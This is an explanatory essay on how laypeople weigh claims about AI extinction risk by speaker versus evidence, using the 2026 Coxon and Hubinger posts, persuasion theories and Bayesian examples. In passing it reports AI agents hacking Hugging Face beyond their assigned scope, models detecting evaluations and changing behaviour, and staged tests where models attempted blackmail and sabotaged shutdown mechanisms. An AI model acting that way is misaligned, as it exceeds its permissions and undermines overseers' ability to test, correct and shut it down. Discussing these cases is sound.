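# Judging claims about AI risk by who makes them

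## Source and content in claims about AI risk

Some people warn that artificial intelligence could do great harm, even kill everyone, and others say it will not. Very few people who hear these claims can check them, so they go by what they know about the speaker, such as a job title, an employer, a Nobel Prize or a shareholding. A *source cue* is any feature of the speaker that a listener uses to judge a claim. The *content* of the claim is the evidence and reasoning for it, whoever presents them. Philosophers and psychologists have long argued over how much weight source cues deserve, and in September 2026 a dispute over two social media posts brought the question to a very large audience.

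### The Coxon and Hubinger posts

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. He was 27 and had worked for three years, mostly at Anthropic's rival OpenAI, on pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from text. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes his posts, in which he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is an AI system smarter than the best human minds. He added that AI's own developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade is out.

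Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on getting AI systems to do what people intend) at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. HuffPost Greece's *Πάνω από 10% η πιθανότητα η ΑΙ να «σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* reproduces a follow-up in which he called the risk from present models low. He was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. Coxon made the same distinction on CNN, saying "Right now there's no risk of extinction," according to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

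*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) points out that more senior people than Coxon had said much the same since 2023, to far smaller audiences. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew roughly one million in two days. Lichtenberg attributes the difference to timing, since the public had already soured on data centers, and adds that a cascade of attention can amplify a true warning as readily as a false one. The number of views therefore doesn't show whether Coxon is right.

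Reactions to the posts varied widely. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that many took Hubinger's for either a communications blunder or calculated fear marketing, weeks before a stock-market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of it might be publicity ahead of the listings, as Dagens PS's *Anthropic-chefen* relays. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, considers such charges clearly false. Outside the labs, people increasingly took the posts as a safety warning. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". The Pentagon rejected the warning, according to Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* mocked the story as "not-at-all breaking news".

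All these people read the same words, but much of their disagreement was about whether the speaker was an honest insider, a manager who forgot that the public could hear him, or a firm with shares to sell.

### Claim, evidence and speaker

Coxon made several claims, and they depend on his word to very different degrees. One is a report of what people at the labs believe. Witness testimony is the right kind of evidence for that claim. Hubinger confirmed it, as did Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, two other Anthropic safety researchers. Benton called the account "broadly accurate". Even a critic, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, grants that a substantial group of lab employees share Coxon's views, though he isn't sure they are a majority.

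The claim that AI really could kill everyone is separate, and the same witnesses' testimony supports it far less, because people can be sincere and mistaken. Their belief counts for about as much as their reasons for it, and those reasons are content, which anyone can present. Coxon pointed to an intrusion that summer in which OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) hacked into another company's infrastructure. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that models can now detect when someone is testing them, and that a lab under pressure to race has to cut corners. Hubinger, as Dagens PS notes, did not explain how AI would actually wipe out humanity.

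The charge that neither company acts responsibly falls somewhere between the two. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that Coxon called the labs' safety work inadequate for the pressure it is under, not fake. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. His case against Anthropic therefore rests largely on an argument about incentives, which a reader can weigh without knowing anything about Coxon.

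The Interconnects essay is unusual in mostly keeping speaker, claim and evidence apart. Its author calls Coxon sincere and has no patience with attacks on his personal details. He denies the claim because he thinks complete extinction is too improbable to be worth discussing, though he takes AI-caused disasters such as attacks on critical infrastructure seriously. He also disputes the evidence, because he sees no proof that recursive self-improvement leads where the labs expect. He argues that human bottlenecks will slow it, and that models that excel at mathematics and programming still have massive limitations in intuition and creativity. But he doesn't keep speaker and evidence apart when he writes that staff at the frontier labs operate with "a religious energy" that distorts their understanding of technical progress. He may be right about the staff, but this leaves open whether AI can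 speed up its own development.

Many others responded only to who was speaking. President Trump called the industry's concerns "a hoax", and Chinese state media dismissed an Anthropic announcement as a response to Chinese competition, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*. Those who are alarmed about AI also appeal to the speaker. Channel 4 News' *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* asks why anyone would not listen to Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has devoted his life to the science of AI. Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, is very dismissive of superintelligence, but he objects to the idea itself. He says that nobody knows how to build such machines and that simply scaling up today's language models will not be nearly enough. Whether or not he is right, readers can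 ask for his reasons.

### How far a layperson can check

"AI is dangerous" covers at least four kinds of claim, and someone without training or inside access can learn much more about some than about others.

Claims about documented incidents are the easiest to judge. In July 2026 a model that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, and OpenAI publicly admitted it. Anthropic and Meta soon acknowledged hacks by their own tools. A layperson cannot read the server logs but can see that the companies are admitting something embarrassing. The sources agree that the Hugging Face break-in happened, but its meaning is harder to settle. CBS News writes that the model "went rogue". An Interconnects essay argues that the agents were trying to do their assigned task, using skills nobody knew they had. A commenter on the essay cites outside investigators, who reported that the agents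 knew the hack was out of scope and very rarely let that stop them.

Laypeople depend on whoever ran a test to report its results. Researchers put a model in a situation they designed and record what it does, and the public sees only the write-up. Only testers with access to the model can repeat the test, and CBS News reports that Anthropic had not shared its Claude Mythos 5.1 model with security bodies outside the United States, which leaves out the UK government's AI Security Institute. Anthropic also concedes in its prospectus (the document a company publishes before it sells shares to the public) that models may detect that they are being evaluated and change their behavior. Journalists also fail to distinguish tests from incidents. Tom's Hardware lists among recent "incidents" an attempt at blackmail by Claude 4 and the sabotage of a shutdown mechanism by OpenAI models, but both occurred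 in scenarios that researchers had staged. The results are still important, but a reader could wrongly conclude that these things happened to customers.

A forecast can only be checked later, and only if the forecaster named an outcome and a date. Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that by the end of next year "things could be out of control already". He gave a date, but because he said "could", a quiet 2027 would not prove him wrong. Cal Newport's reassuring forecast is no easier to disprove. He says that superintelligence, if it is possible at all, is "many, many key technical innovations away", but he gives no date and no way to count the innovations.

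A person's *p(doom)* is the probability they give that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People give these probabilities for different outcomes, so the figures can't be compared directly. Hubinger's figure is for the death of all humans within ten years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave 25% for things going "really, really badly". In the 2024 survey that Alexander cites, over half of the 1,580 AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Reports of the same person's estimate can also differ. Axios puts Hinton's at 10% to 20%, while Alexander quotes him at between 10% and 50%.

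Waiting won't settle the disagreement either, because ten years of survival would be weak evidence, and if humanity died out, nobody would be left to compare the claims. Suppose Hubinger's figure is exactly 10%, a critic's is zero, and everyone is still here after ten years. The critic gave that outcome a probability of 1 and Hubinger gave it 0.9. The *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one claim than under the other, is 1 divided by 0.9, or about 1.11. Someone who began with the two views at even odds would end the decade at only about 53 to 47 in the critic's favor.

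As The Next Web puts it, subjective probabilities on unprecedented events are not measurements, and that must also apply to estimates from researchers who put the risk at effectively zero. Axios suggests that 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a lab, but people outside hear it as they would the odds of a plane crash. A layperson can only trust or disregard the number itself, but can ask which event it refers to and by when, and can look at the incidents, tests and forecasts behind it.

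### Source credibility and two models of persuasion

*Source credibility* is how competent and honest an audience thinks a speaker is. Psychologists call these qualities *expertise* and *trustworthiness*, and a speaker can have one without the other.

Coxon knows how the labs train their models and what his colleagues say over lunch, but he didn't work on forecasting or alignment. Leaving Anthropic two months before any of his shares vested is evidence of his honesty, though he still has equity in OpenAI. Hubinger works on alignment, but for a company that was about to go public. A listener who cares most about expertise will probably prefer Hubinger, and one who worries about motives may prefer Coxon. Neither is mistaken about the facts. Credibility is the audience's judgment, and a credible speaker can still be wrong. Fame, age and likeability are also cues about a source, but they are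 not part of expertise or honesty, the two halves of credibility.

Two theories from social psychology give similar explanations of when such cues persuade people. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the first, the *elaboration likelihood model*, around 1980. Elaboration means thinking through the arguments in a message and comparing them with what one already knows. How much people do this depends on their motivation, such as whether the issue affects them or they expect to have to defend their view, and on their ability, which includes background knowledge, time and freedom from distraction. People with plenty of both follow what Petty and Cacioppo call the central route, where they are persuaded by strong arguments but not weak ones. People short of either tend toward the peripheral route, where they rely on something easier to judge, such as the speaker's title or the number of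 reasons given. The two routes are ends of a scale, and most people fall somewhere between them. According to the theory, views that people reach by thinking also last longer and stand up better to counterarguments.

The speaker influences readers at every level of attention, but in different ways. Someone scrolling past Coxon's post may think "Anthropic researcher, he should know" and move on with a new opinion. Someone deciding whether to read the whole thread may do so because of who wrote it. Even a careful reader may interpret the arguments according to what she thinks of him. She may read "could be out of control" as restraint if she believes Coxon is an honest whistleblower, or as hedging if she thinks he wants attention.

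Shelly Chaiken's *heuristic-systematic model*, also from 1980, is similar in many ways. It distinguishes systematic processing, the careful study of content, from heuristic processing, the use of a rule of thumb such as "experts are usually right". Chaiken and her colleagues later added that people stop thinking once they feel as confident as they want to be. If the rule of thumb makes them confident enough, they don't examine the argument. When the stakes are higher, they want more confidence, so they think more. Both processes can also run at once, and their effects can add up when the expert and the evidence agree. Evidence that plainly contradicts the expert can override the rule of thumb, but when the evidence is ambiguous, the rule of thumb tends to determine how people interpret it.

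On either theory, a warning that AI may kill everyone gives listeners a strong motive to examine the claim but doesn't make them better able to do so. They become less able as the claims move from break-ins to probabilities of extinction, so source cues probably weigh most on the claims with the highest stakes. Petty, Cacioppo and Chaiken were describing how people judge claims, not how they ought to, so their theories don't settle whether source cues should carry that weight.

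### Three positions and four questions

There are three main positions on how people should judge claims about AI risk. The first is that a listener should judge the argument alone, because the quality of evidence doesn't depend on who presents it. The second is that most people cannot judge the argument and should defer to trusted sources. *Deference* means adopting a belief because a competent and honest person or group holds it, without checking the reasons. The third is that listeners should discount any speaker who stands to gain when people believe the claim, whether the claim is alarming or reassuring.

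Much of the quarrel between them turns on four questions that evidence can help to answer.

1. Does the volume of AI news hide what matters, so that people need somebody to filter it for them?
2. When people change their minds about AI risk, is it the presenter or the substance that changes them?
3. Does trust in a presenter lead to *uncritical acceptance*, meaning belief that follows the presenter and does not change with the quality of the evidence, whether it runs to optimism or to pessimism?
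4. Have the sources that seem credible actually been accurate?

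## The case for judging the argument, whoever makes it

Coxon's argument that racing makes a lab cut corners would be no better or worse if a taxi driver had made it. People who want to judge the argument alone would treat every claim about AI this way where they can. They accept that a speaker's identity is useful when a listener has nothing else to go on. Once the speaker has given reasons, they say, listeners should ignore who the speaker is, including any Nobel Prize or shareholding.

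Part of their case is that, logically, a claim isn't false just because its backers gain when people believe it. Claiming that AI will kill everyone within ten years can bring a safety researcher funding and importance, and denying it can help a company sell its products. If an interested backer were enough to refute a claim, both the claim and its denial would be false, which is impossible. Admirable backers don't prove a claim either. Hinton thinks the danger is real and other eminent computer scientists don't, and they can't both be right.

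### Attacks on the speaker

The *genetic fallacy* is to accept or reject a claim because of where it came from. People commit it when they argue that AI can't be dangerous because the idea of machines turning on their makers comes from science fiction, or that AI must be dangerous because the idea of AI as a mere tool comes from company brochures. They may be right about where these ideas came from, but they haven't mentioned anything that an AI system can or can't do.

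A *circumstantial ad hominem* dismisses a claim because of the speaker's job, interests or allegiances. Anyone who responded to Hubinger's post by thinking "his employer is about to sell shares, so the risk can't be 10%" made this mistake. A listener could make the same mistake about a chip manufacturer who says that AI will stay under control, by thinking "he would lose billions if people were afraid, so they should be afraid". Lander University's *Ad Hominem and Related Fallacies* quotes the philosopher James Cargile, who writes that evidence that a source is likely to be wrong "is not evidence against the claim". If the manufacturer would call AI safe whatever the truth was, his statement has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the listener should go back to what she believed before he spoke, not to the opposite of what he said.

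Not every philosopher agrees that this is a fallacy. In *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?*, Hitchcock describes a talk on climate change in which the speaker showed a slide stating that almost all criticism of climate predictions is backed by people with much to lose. Hitchcock later suggested to him that such remarks warn the audience to examine the critics' arguments very carefully, and the speaker agreed. Hitchcock concludes that a charge of bias can rightly put an audience on its guard. He grants that treating the charge as proof that the argument is bad would be a mistake, but he thinks real people don't do that. His evidence for this last point is thin, because the speaker was agreeing with a charitable reading that Hitchcock had offered him. The speaker's own first answer was only that the critics weren't motivated by a scientific interest in the truth.

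Hitchcock also distinguishes between doubting a statement that rests on the speaker's word and answering an argument. This distinction matters for claims about AI. Readers had to take Hubinger's figure largely on his word, so it was fair to ask about his motives. But Coxon gave a reason for the point about racing, and a reader who replies that Coxon wants attention hasn't answered the argument.

Hitchcock even defends the retort "you too" (*tu quoque*). People asked why anyone who believes that AI may kill everybody would help build it. On Hitchcock's account, that question is legitimate because the speaker has to explain an apparent conflict between words and actions. But the question doesn't show that the risk is small. Hubinger could be right about the risk and wrong to work at Anthropic, or he could think that his work there lowers the risk.

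C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian apologist, invented the word *Bulverism* in a 1941 essay for the habit of assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining how he came to be so silly. Dickieson (2017) retells the story in *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up*. The imaginary Ezekiel Bulver hears his father say that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies, "Oh, you say that because you are a man," and the boy realizes that he need never refute anybody again. Lewis was thinking of Freudian and Marxist critics of religion, according to *C. S. Lewis Among the Postmodernists*, but people can argue about AI in the same way. A Bulverist could write that Coxon believes in extinction because he is 27 and wants to feel important, or that Newport calls superintelligence remote because he can't bear the thought of a machine that outdoes him. In both cases the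 Bulverist would be assuming that the claim is wrong without showing it.

Lewis compares this to checking a bank balance. Suppose a man does his accounts and concludes that he has a large balance, but a friend suspects wishful thinking. The friend can find out only by working through the sum himself. The man's psychology is worth studying only if the sum is wrong, when it may help to explain the mistake.

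Lewis adds that every belief has causes, and that a reason is a special kind of cause. The Bulverist says his own beliefs come from reasons and his opponent's come only from other causes, and his opponent can say the same about him. The Interconnects remark about "religious energy" at the labs describes a cause other than a reason, but it isn't Bulverism, because Interconnects also gave reasons for doubting the labs' forecast.

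### How evidence screens off authority

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and has long warned that AI could cause extinction, put the case in terms of probability in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). He imagines that Arthur hears surprising statements about rocks from Barry, a famous geologist, and Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent who has psychotic episodes. Neither gives reasons, and Arthur believes Barry's statement with 90% confidence and Charles's with 10%. Arthur then hears two surprising statements about physics. David supports his with a detailed case and references, while Ernie's argument is full of logical leaps, though both insist they have given the best argument they can. Arthur again believes David's statement with 90% confidence and Ernie's with 10%.

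So far a strong speaker and a strong argument seem to count equally. Now suppose Barry and Charles make equally good technical cases with references that check out, and David and Ernie have the same credentials. If Arthur can follow the technical material, Barry's lead over Charles should almost vanish, while David's lead over Ernie should stay as large as it was.

Yudkowsky explains the difference with a slippery sidewalk. A sprinkler runs for 10% of the night, and the sidewalk is slippery 90% of the time when the sprinkler is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery sidewalk at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is running should put it at 90%, and learning that it is also night doesn't change that estimate, because night affects the sidewalk only through the sprinkler. This is called *screening off*, where knowing one piece of evidence makes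 another uninformative.

Expert opinion works the same way if truth and opinion are connected like this:

truth → evidence → expert endorsement

If a claim is true, evidence for it tends to turn up, and experts who see the evidence tend to endorse the claim. A listener who knows only about the endorsement can reason backward. The expert probably saw good evidence, so the claim is probably true. A listener who has seen the evidence herself has no need of this detour. With T for the truth of the claim, A for the argument or evidence and E for the endorsement, the condition is

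P(T | A, E) = P(T | A)

Someone who knows both the evidence and the endorsement should give the claim the same probability as someone who knows only the evidence.

The arrows run in one direction only, so giving a theory's supporters more prestige doesn't make the theory true. In a comment under *Hug the Query*, a companion essay, Yudkowsky adds noise and bias as influences on what experts believe. They affect the endorsement but not the evidence or the truth. In this scheme, shares in an AI company are a possible source of bias. They are a good reason to trust the owner's endorsement less, but they don't weaken a calculation that the reader has checked herself.

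The companion essay advises looking for evidence as close to the question as possible. When the Wright brothers claimed that their plane would fly, someone who compared credentials would have sided with the physicist Lord Kelvin over two bicycle mechanics. Someone who could follow the brothers' calculations needed the credentials much less, and someone who watched the plane fly hardly needed the calculations. Yudkowsky applies this to judging people by their rationality as well as by their rank. A person who has learned a long list of cognitive biases can always accuse an opponent of one, but the accusation doesn't settle any question of fact.

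Events have already tested some claims about AI. Once OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, nobody needed to compare the credentials of people who had said that such a thing could or couldn't happen. Claims about extinction can't be tested this way, so readers can only check the calculations. One commenter asked Yudkowsky whether he would still trust his eyes if he saw the Wright brothers fly and they were professional magicians. That question makes sense for AI demonstrations too, because a company can stage them and choose which ones to show. Readers then have to consider the company's honesty when deciding whether to trust its account of the test.

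### A worked example

Suppose a company claims that its new model will refuse to help with cyberattacks, and a reader gives the claim a 30% chance of being true. The model would pass a certain test 90% of the time if the claim is true and 10% of the time if it is false. An expert sees only the test result. She endorses the claim after 95% of passes and, by mistake, after 5% of failures.

The reader first hears only that the expert has endorsed the claim. If the claim is true, the chance of an endorsement is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.86. If it is false, the chance is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.14. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, then gives

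P(T | E) = (0.3 × 0.86) / (0.3 × 0.86 + 0.7 × 0.14) ≈ 72%

If the reader instead sees for herself that the model passed, the calculation is

P(T | A) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 79%

When she then hears about the endorsement, she multiplies both parts of the fraction by 0.95, so the answer is still 79%. The table shows the same numbers as counts, which are easier to follow, for 2,000 hypothetical claims of this kind.

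| What the reader knows | True claims | False claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 600 | 1,400 | 30% |
| The expert endorsed it | 516 | 196 | 72% |
| The model passed | 540 | 140 | 79% |
| The model passed and the expert endorsed it | 513 | 133 | 79% |
| The model failed and the expert endorsed it | 3 | 63 | 5% |

The endorsement alone raises a reader's estimate from 30% to 72%, most of the way to what she would believe if she had seen a pass on the test. But it doesn't screen off the test in return, so a reader who already knows about the endorsement should still want to see the result. A pass would raise her estimate to 79%, and a failure would lower it to about 5%.

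A publicist who endorses every claim, whatever the test shows, would leave the reader's confidence in the claim at 30%. Once she has seen the passing result, her confidence should be 79% whether the expert, the publicist or nobody has endorsed the claim. The arithmetic would be the same for a campaigner who endorses every warning, such as the claim that the model will sabotage its own monitoring.

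### When the expert still has something to add

The example works because the reader understands the test and the expert knows nothing else relevant. Yudkowsky accepts that the equation fails if either condition isn't met. He writes that technical arguments are "just impressive noises" to someone who can't follow them, and that good authorities are more likely to know of counterevidence that nobody has mentioned.

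Suppose the reader gets a technical report of the test and has only a 70% chance of correctly judging whether the model passed. If she reads it as a pass, she should think the claim is about 45% likely to be true. The expert's endorsement alone would have raised that to 72%, and both together raise it to about 76%. Her own reading still helps a little, but the expert now helps her much more. Much AI research is like this for a layperson, who can read a whole paper and still misjudge what the experiment showed.

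A reader may also understand every published argument and overlook the ones nobody has made yet. One example is Yudkowsky's view that AI would have a "fast take-off", going from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a very short time. Some writers argued for this in the early and mid-2000s. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* contends that great confidence in it was unreasonable at the time, because its supporters hadn't addressed many possible arguments for a slower course. When other people later published such arguments, a number of readers became much more sympathetic to a slow take-off. Before then, readers who judged only the arguments in print couldn't weigh the missing ones, though they could have noticed that almost nobody had tried to make the opposing case.

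Finally, the expert may know things that she hasn't said. Suppose the reader who understands the test perfectly has seen the model pass, but the expert has also studied the model's training and can spot half of the false claims that slip through. After a pass, she endorses 95% of true claims but only 50% of false ones. Her endorsement should then raise the reader's confidence in the claim from 79% to 88%. If she withholds it, the reader's confidence should drop to about 28%, so her silence can outweigh the test result.

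Employees of AI labs often see unpublished results and hear what their colleagues worry about, and they may not be free to repeat it. Other experts can't put everything they know into words, because they judge a step in an argument by intuitions that took decades to form. Yudkowsky gives the example of E. T. Jaynes, a physicist who wrote on probability and had fifty more years of experience than he did. If both made the same statement about probability, he thinks people should believe Jaynes slightly more. But Yudkowsky had also found a small error in one of Jaynes's books, and the algebra was enough to prove it, regardless of Jaynes's greater experience.

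Aristotle thought that a speaker's character persuades most where certainty is impossible and opinions are divided, as Lander University notes. That describes long-range claims about AI very well, but it doesn't make the fallacies valid. In all these cases the expert matters because she may have seen or understood something that the reader hasn't, and the reader can ask her what it is. If she can explain it, her authority matters less.

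### Scott Alexander's objection

All of this assumes that a reader who can follow an argument will find good ones more convincing than bad ones. Alexander (2019), in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, doubts that most people can assume this. When he was young, he read *Ages in Chaos*, Immanuel Velikovsky's revised account of ancient history, and found it so obviously correct that he could barely be bothered to look for rebuttals. Then he read the rebuttals and couldn't believe he had been so dumb. The replies to those rebuttals convinced him again, and he changed his mind this way several more times. He finally decided to believe what archaeology professors believe, and he will now keep to the mainstream view even when a brilliant argument against it makes complete sense to him.

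He defends this with the same probability theory that Yudkowsky uses. If someone finds false arguments as convincing as true ones, then being convinced by an argument is no evidence that it is true. In the worked example, such a reader could tell a pass from a failure no better than a coin toss could, so he should stay at 30% whatever the report seems to show.

Alexander thinks that for 99% of people, 99% of the time, it is a mistake to act on an idea just because the argument for it seems sound. Otherwise any politician, swindler or smooth-talking lover could argue them into anything. He approves of doctors who ignore exciting new studies until reviewers have examined the whole literature. More speculatively, he suggests that engineers are so common among terrorists because clever people who have never been harmed by a bad argument will act on one.

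A law student commenting on the essay gives another example. The student writes that early in the twentieth century there were "VERY good, VERY convincing arguments" for compulsory sterilization, and that in *Buck v. Bell* they persuaded all but one justice of the US Supreme Court. This supports Alexander's fear of good arguments, but it is a problem for his remedy, because the prestigious people had fallen for them and a citizen who deferred to the court would have been wrong too.

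The objection fully applies to AI. A layperson can read a fluent essay concluding that humans will be extinct within ten years, and then an equally fluent one concluding that language models are a dead end. Experiments can show how the average reader rates arguments about AI risk, but each reader still has to ask how easily he is fooled.

The best reply begins with how Alexander stopped believing Velikovsky. He read other cranks, who all seemed to prove their theories, but the theories contradicted one another. Noah's flood couldn't be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. He inferred from the content of the books that he was gullible about ancient history, which required no knowledge of archaeology. The inference applied only to that subject. Alexander writes that he trusts his own reason in most cases, except for "infamously deceptive arguments in fields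 I know little about".

Readers can test their judgment about AI risk by reading the best alarming case and the best reassuring one before they settle on either. Readers who find both completely convincing should give their own conviction little weight on that question. They may still judge narrower questions well, such as whether a forecast has a date or whether a critic is rebutting a claim that nobody made.

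Alexander's solution of deferring to experts is also harder to use for AI risk. In ancient history, he could rely on a profession that largely agrees. AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction range from almost zero to substantial, so a reader who stops judging arguments must still choose between experts, a problem that the philosopher Alvin Goldman has studied. The reader also can't just accept whatever doesn't sound weird, because what sounds weird varies between groups. Alexander points out that in some circles it sounds weird to say that astrology doesn't work. Among some AI researchers, it may sound weird to expect the next twenty years to be ordinary.

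Someone also has to judge the argument. The expert in the worked example is useful to the reader only because she looks at the test and responds to it. If she endorsed whatever her most respected colleague endorsed, she would add nothing to that colleague's opinion, and if nobody looked at the test, their agreement would be worthless. Alexander is glad that some people never learn his kind of helplessness. He writes that they are more likely to become Velikovskians, but are also the only ones who can discover that a belief everyone holds is wrong.

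## The case for relying on trusted sources

Most people believe that smoking causes lung cancer, but very few have read the studies. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists this among the things he believes without having the evidence himself, along with the diagnosis of his irregular heartbeat and the claim that his carburetor makes his car stall. He argues that such beliefs can be rational, and that thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational.

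Suppose a researcher has good evidence that AI models can tell when someone is testing them. A layperson lacks that evidence but has good reason to think the researcher did the necessary work. On Hardwig's view, she has good reason to believe the claim, even if she couldn't run the experiment, judge whether it was sound or understand the write-up. Otherwise, most of what anyone believes in a complex society would be irrational. And the more a society knew, the less rational its members would become, because each of them could check a smaller share of that knowledge.

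She could try to study the subject until she can judge for herself. Hardwig agrees that people can do this for a few subjects, but he thinks anyone who tried it for all of them would end up with "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested" beliefs. Scientists can't manage it either. He describes a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists worked a combined 50 years or so to collect the data, and one of the five groups that analyzed it put in about 60 more. Many of the authors wouldn't know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.

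The layperson can still raise objections, but Hardwig thinks experts have to decide whether an objection matters. She may have to accept that her objection is bad even though it still seems good to her. He makes an exception for charges that the expert is lying, has a stake in the answer or is giving in to pressure from colleagues. He says these charges matter more coming from a layperson than from another expert, because another expert can test the argument itself.

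This is a strong case for deferring to experts when they agree. Hardwig concedes that when they disagree, a layperson who can't work out which experts are better has to suspend belief or settle the question on some basis that isn't rational.

### Two researchers who disagree

Goldman (2001) asks in *Experts* whether a novice can have good reasons to trust one expert over another while remaining a novice. He lists five kinds of evidence that might help. For example, a novice might hear from two AI researchers who disagree. Ruth thinks there is a serious chance that people will lose control of AI within ten years, and Daniel thinks there is almost none.

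The novice can listen to Ruth and Daniel argue. Many of their statements will be *esoteric*, Goldman's word for statements that only experts can check. Ruth might say that a model's internal activity shows it had recognized a test. The novice can't tell whether this is true, or how much it would prove. But if Daniel has a reply to each of Ruth's points and she never has a reply to his, Goldman thinks this is some evidence that Daniel knows more, even if the novice can't judge any of the replies. Goldman is warier of speed and polish, because coaching can produce both. Giving frequent interviews can also make a researcher sound fluent, regardless of how much she knows.

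Credentials are another kind of evidence. Goldman treats them as a form of agreement between experts, since the people who award a degree confirm that the student has mastered what they consider the basic facts and methods. A doctorate in machine learning is therefore good evidence that Ruth understands how models learn. It is weaker evidence that she knows whether people will lose control of AI in ten years, because her examiners didn't test her on that and may not have known the answer. Hinton's Nobel Prize has the same limit. Goldman also cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who found that mental health professionals had many credentials but doubtful expertise.

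The novice can ask what Ruth and Daniel stand to gain. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. If Daniel owns shares in an AI company and Ruth has no stake in the answer, the novice has a reason to trust Ruth more. But Ruth's institute may depend on donors who worry about AI. Goldman adds that a whole field can exaggerate its findings to attract funding, which novices find hard to detect because everyone they might ask belongs to the field.

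Goldman thinks past success may be the best evidence of all. A novice in 2000 couldn't check a prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone standing in Santa Fe that day will be able to. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, people who know no astronomy can conclude that she has special knowledge. They can then give some credit to the students she trains and the colleagues she recommends. Ruth and Daniel can't build a record on extinction, but they may have made shorter-range predictions about AI that have already come true or failed.

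The remaining kind of evidence is the number of other experts who agree with each of them. A novice can badly misread this number, even though it looks like the easiest evidence to use. Calculating how much one expert's word is worth helps show why.

### How much one person's word is worth

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann developed a simple model of testimony, and the psychologists Ulrike Hahn, Adam Harris and Adam Corner have used the same Bayesian approach to study how an argument and its source combine. In the model, the speaker is informed with probability r. An informed speaker makes the claim if it is true and doesn't if it is false. An uninformed speaker makes the claim with probability a, whether or not it is true. The likelihood ratio is therefore

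(r + (1 − r)a) / ((1 − r)a)

The top line is the chance of hearing the claim if it is true, in which case informed speakers and some uninformed ones will make it. The bottom line is the chance of hearing it if it is false, in which case only uninformed speakers will make it.

Goldman illustrates r with a woman who sits in a parked car with her eyes closed and hears a man describing the vehicles that go by. She has reason to believe him until she opens her eyes and sees that he is wearing a blindfold. His descriptions are the same as before, but she now knows that he is uninformed, so r is zero and the ratio is 1.

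Suppose a listener thinks 10% of warnings of a certain kind, such as "this model will try to disable its monitoring", are true. The table shows what happens with 1,000 such warnings, 100 true and 900 false.

| Speaker | True claims asserted | False claims asserted | Likelihood ratio | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed half the time, otherwise warns half the time (r = 0.5, a = 0.5) | 75 | 225 | 3 | 25% |
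| Informed half the time, otherwise always warns (r = 0.5, a = 1) | 100 | 450 | 2 | 18% |
| Informed half the time, otherwise seldom warns (r = 0.5, a = 0.1) | 55 | 45 | 11 | 55% |
| Never informed (r = 0, a = 0.5) | 50 | 450 | 1 | 10% |

If someone knows the answer half the time and warns of danger unless he knows there is none, his warning should still raise a listener's estimate of the risk from 10% to 18%. Dismissing a habitual alarmist completely is therefore a mistake, unless the listener thinks he never knows the answer. Similarly, when a company spokesman calls every model safe unless he knows otherwise, his reassurance is weak evidence of safety, but the listener should take a refusal to give it very seriously.

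The listener has to estimate r and a herself from the kinds of evidence Goldman lists, and she may be tempted to choose a low r for anyone she disagrees with. For extinction, r may be low for everybody, since nobody has seen a superintelligence. If r is 0.1 and a is 0.5, the ratio is only about 1.2, and the warning should raise her probability of extinction from 10% to about 12%.

### Why independence matters

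If several people reach the same conclusion independently, the listener can multiply their likelihood ratios. With five people and a ratio of 3 for each, her estimate rises from 10% to 25% after the first, then to 50%, 75%, 90% and about 96%. But if four of the five are repeating what the other one told them, she should stay at 25%.

Goldman shows this with the example of a guru and his followers. Once the listener knows what the guru believes, she should ask how much more likely a follower is to agree if the guru is right than if he is wrong. A follower who believes whatever the guru believes is certain to agree in both cases, so the ratio is 1 and his agreement adds no evidence, even though he is exactly as reliable as the guru. The same is true of a follower who agrees only 80% or 40% of the time, if he agrees equally often whether the guru is right or wrong.

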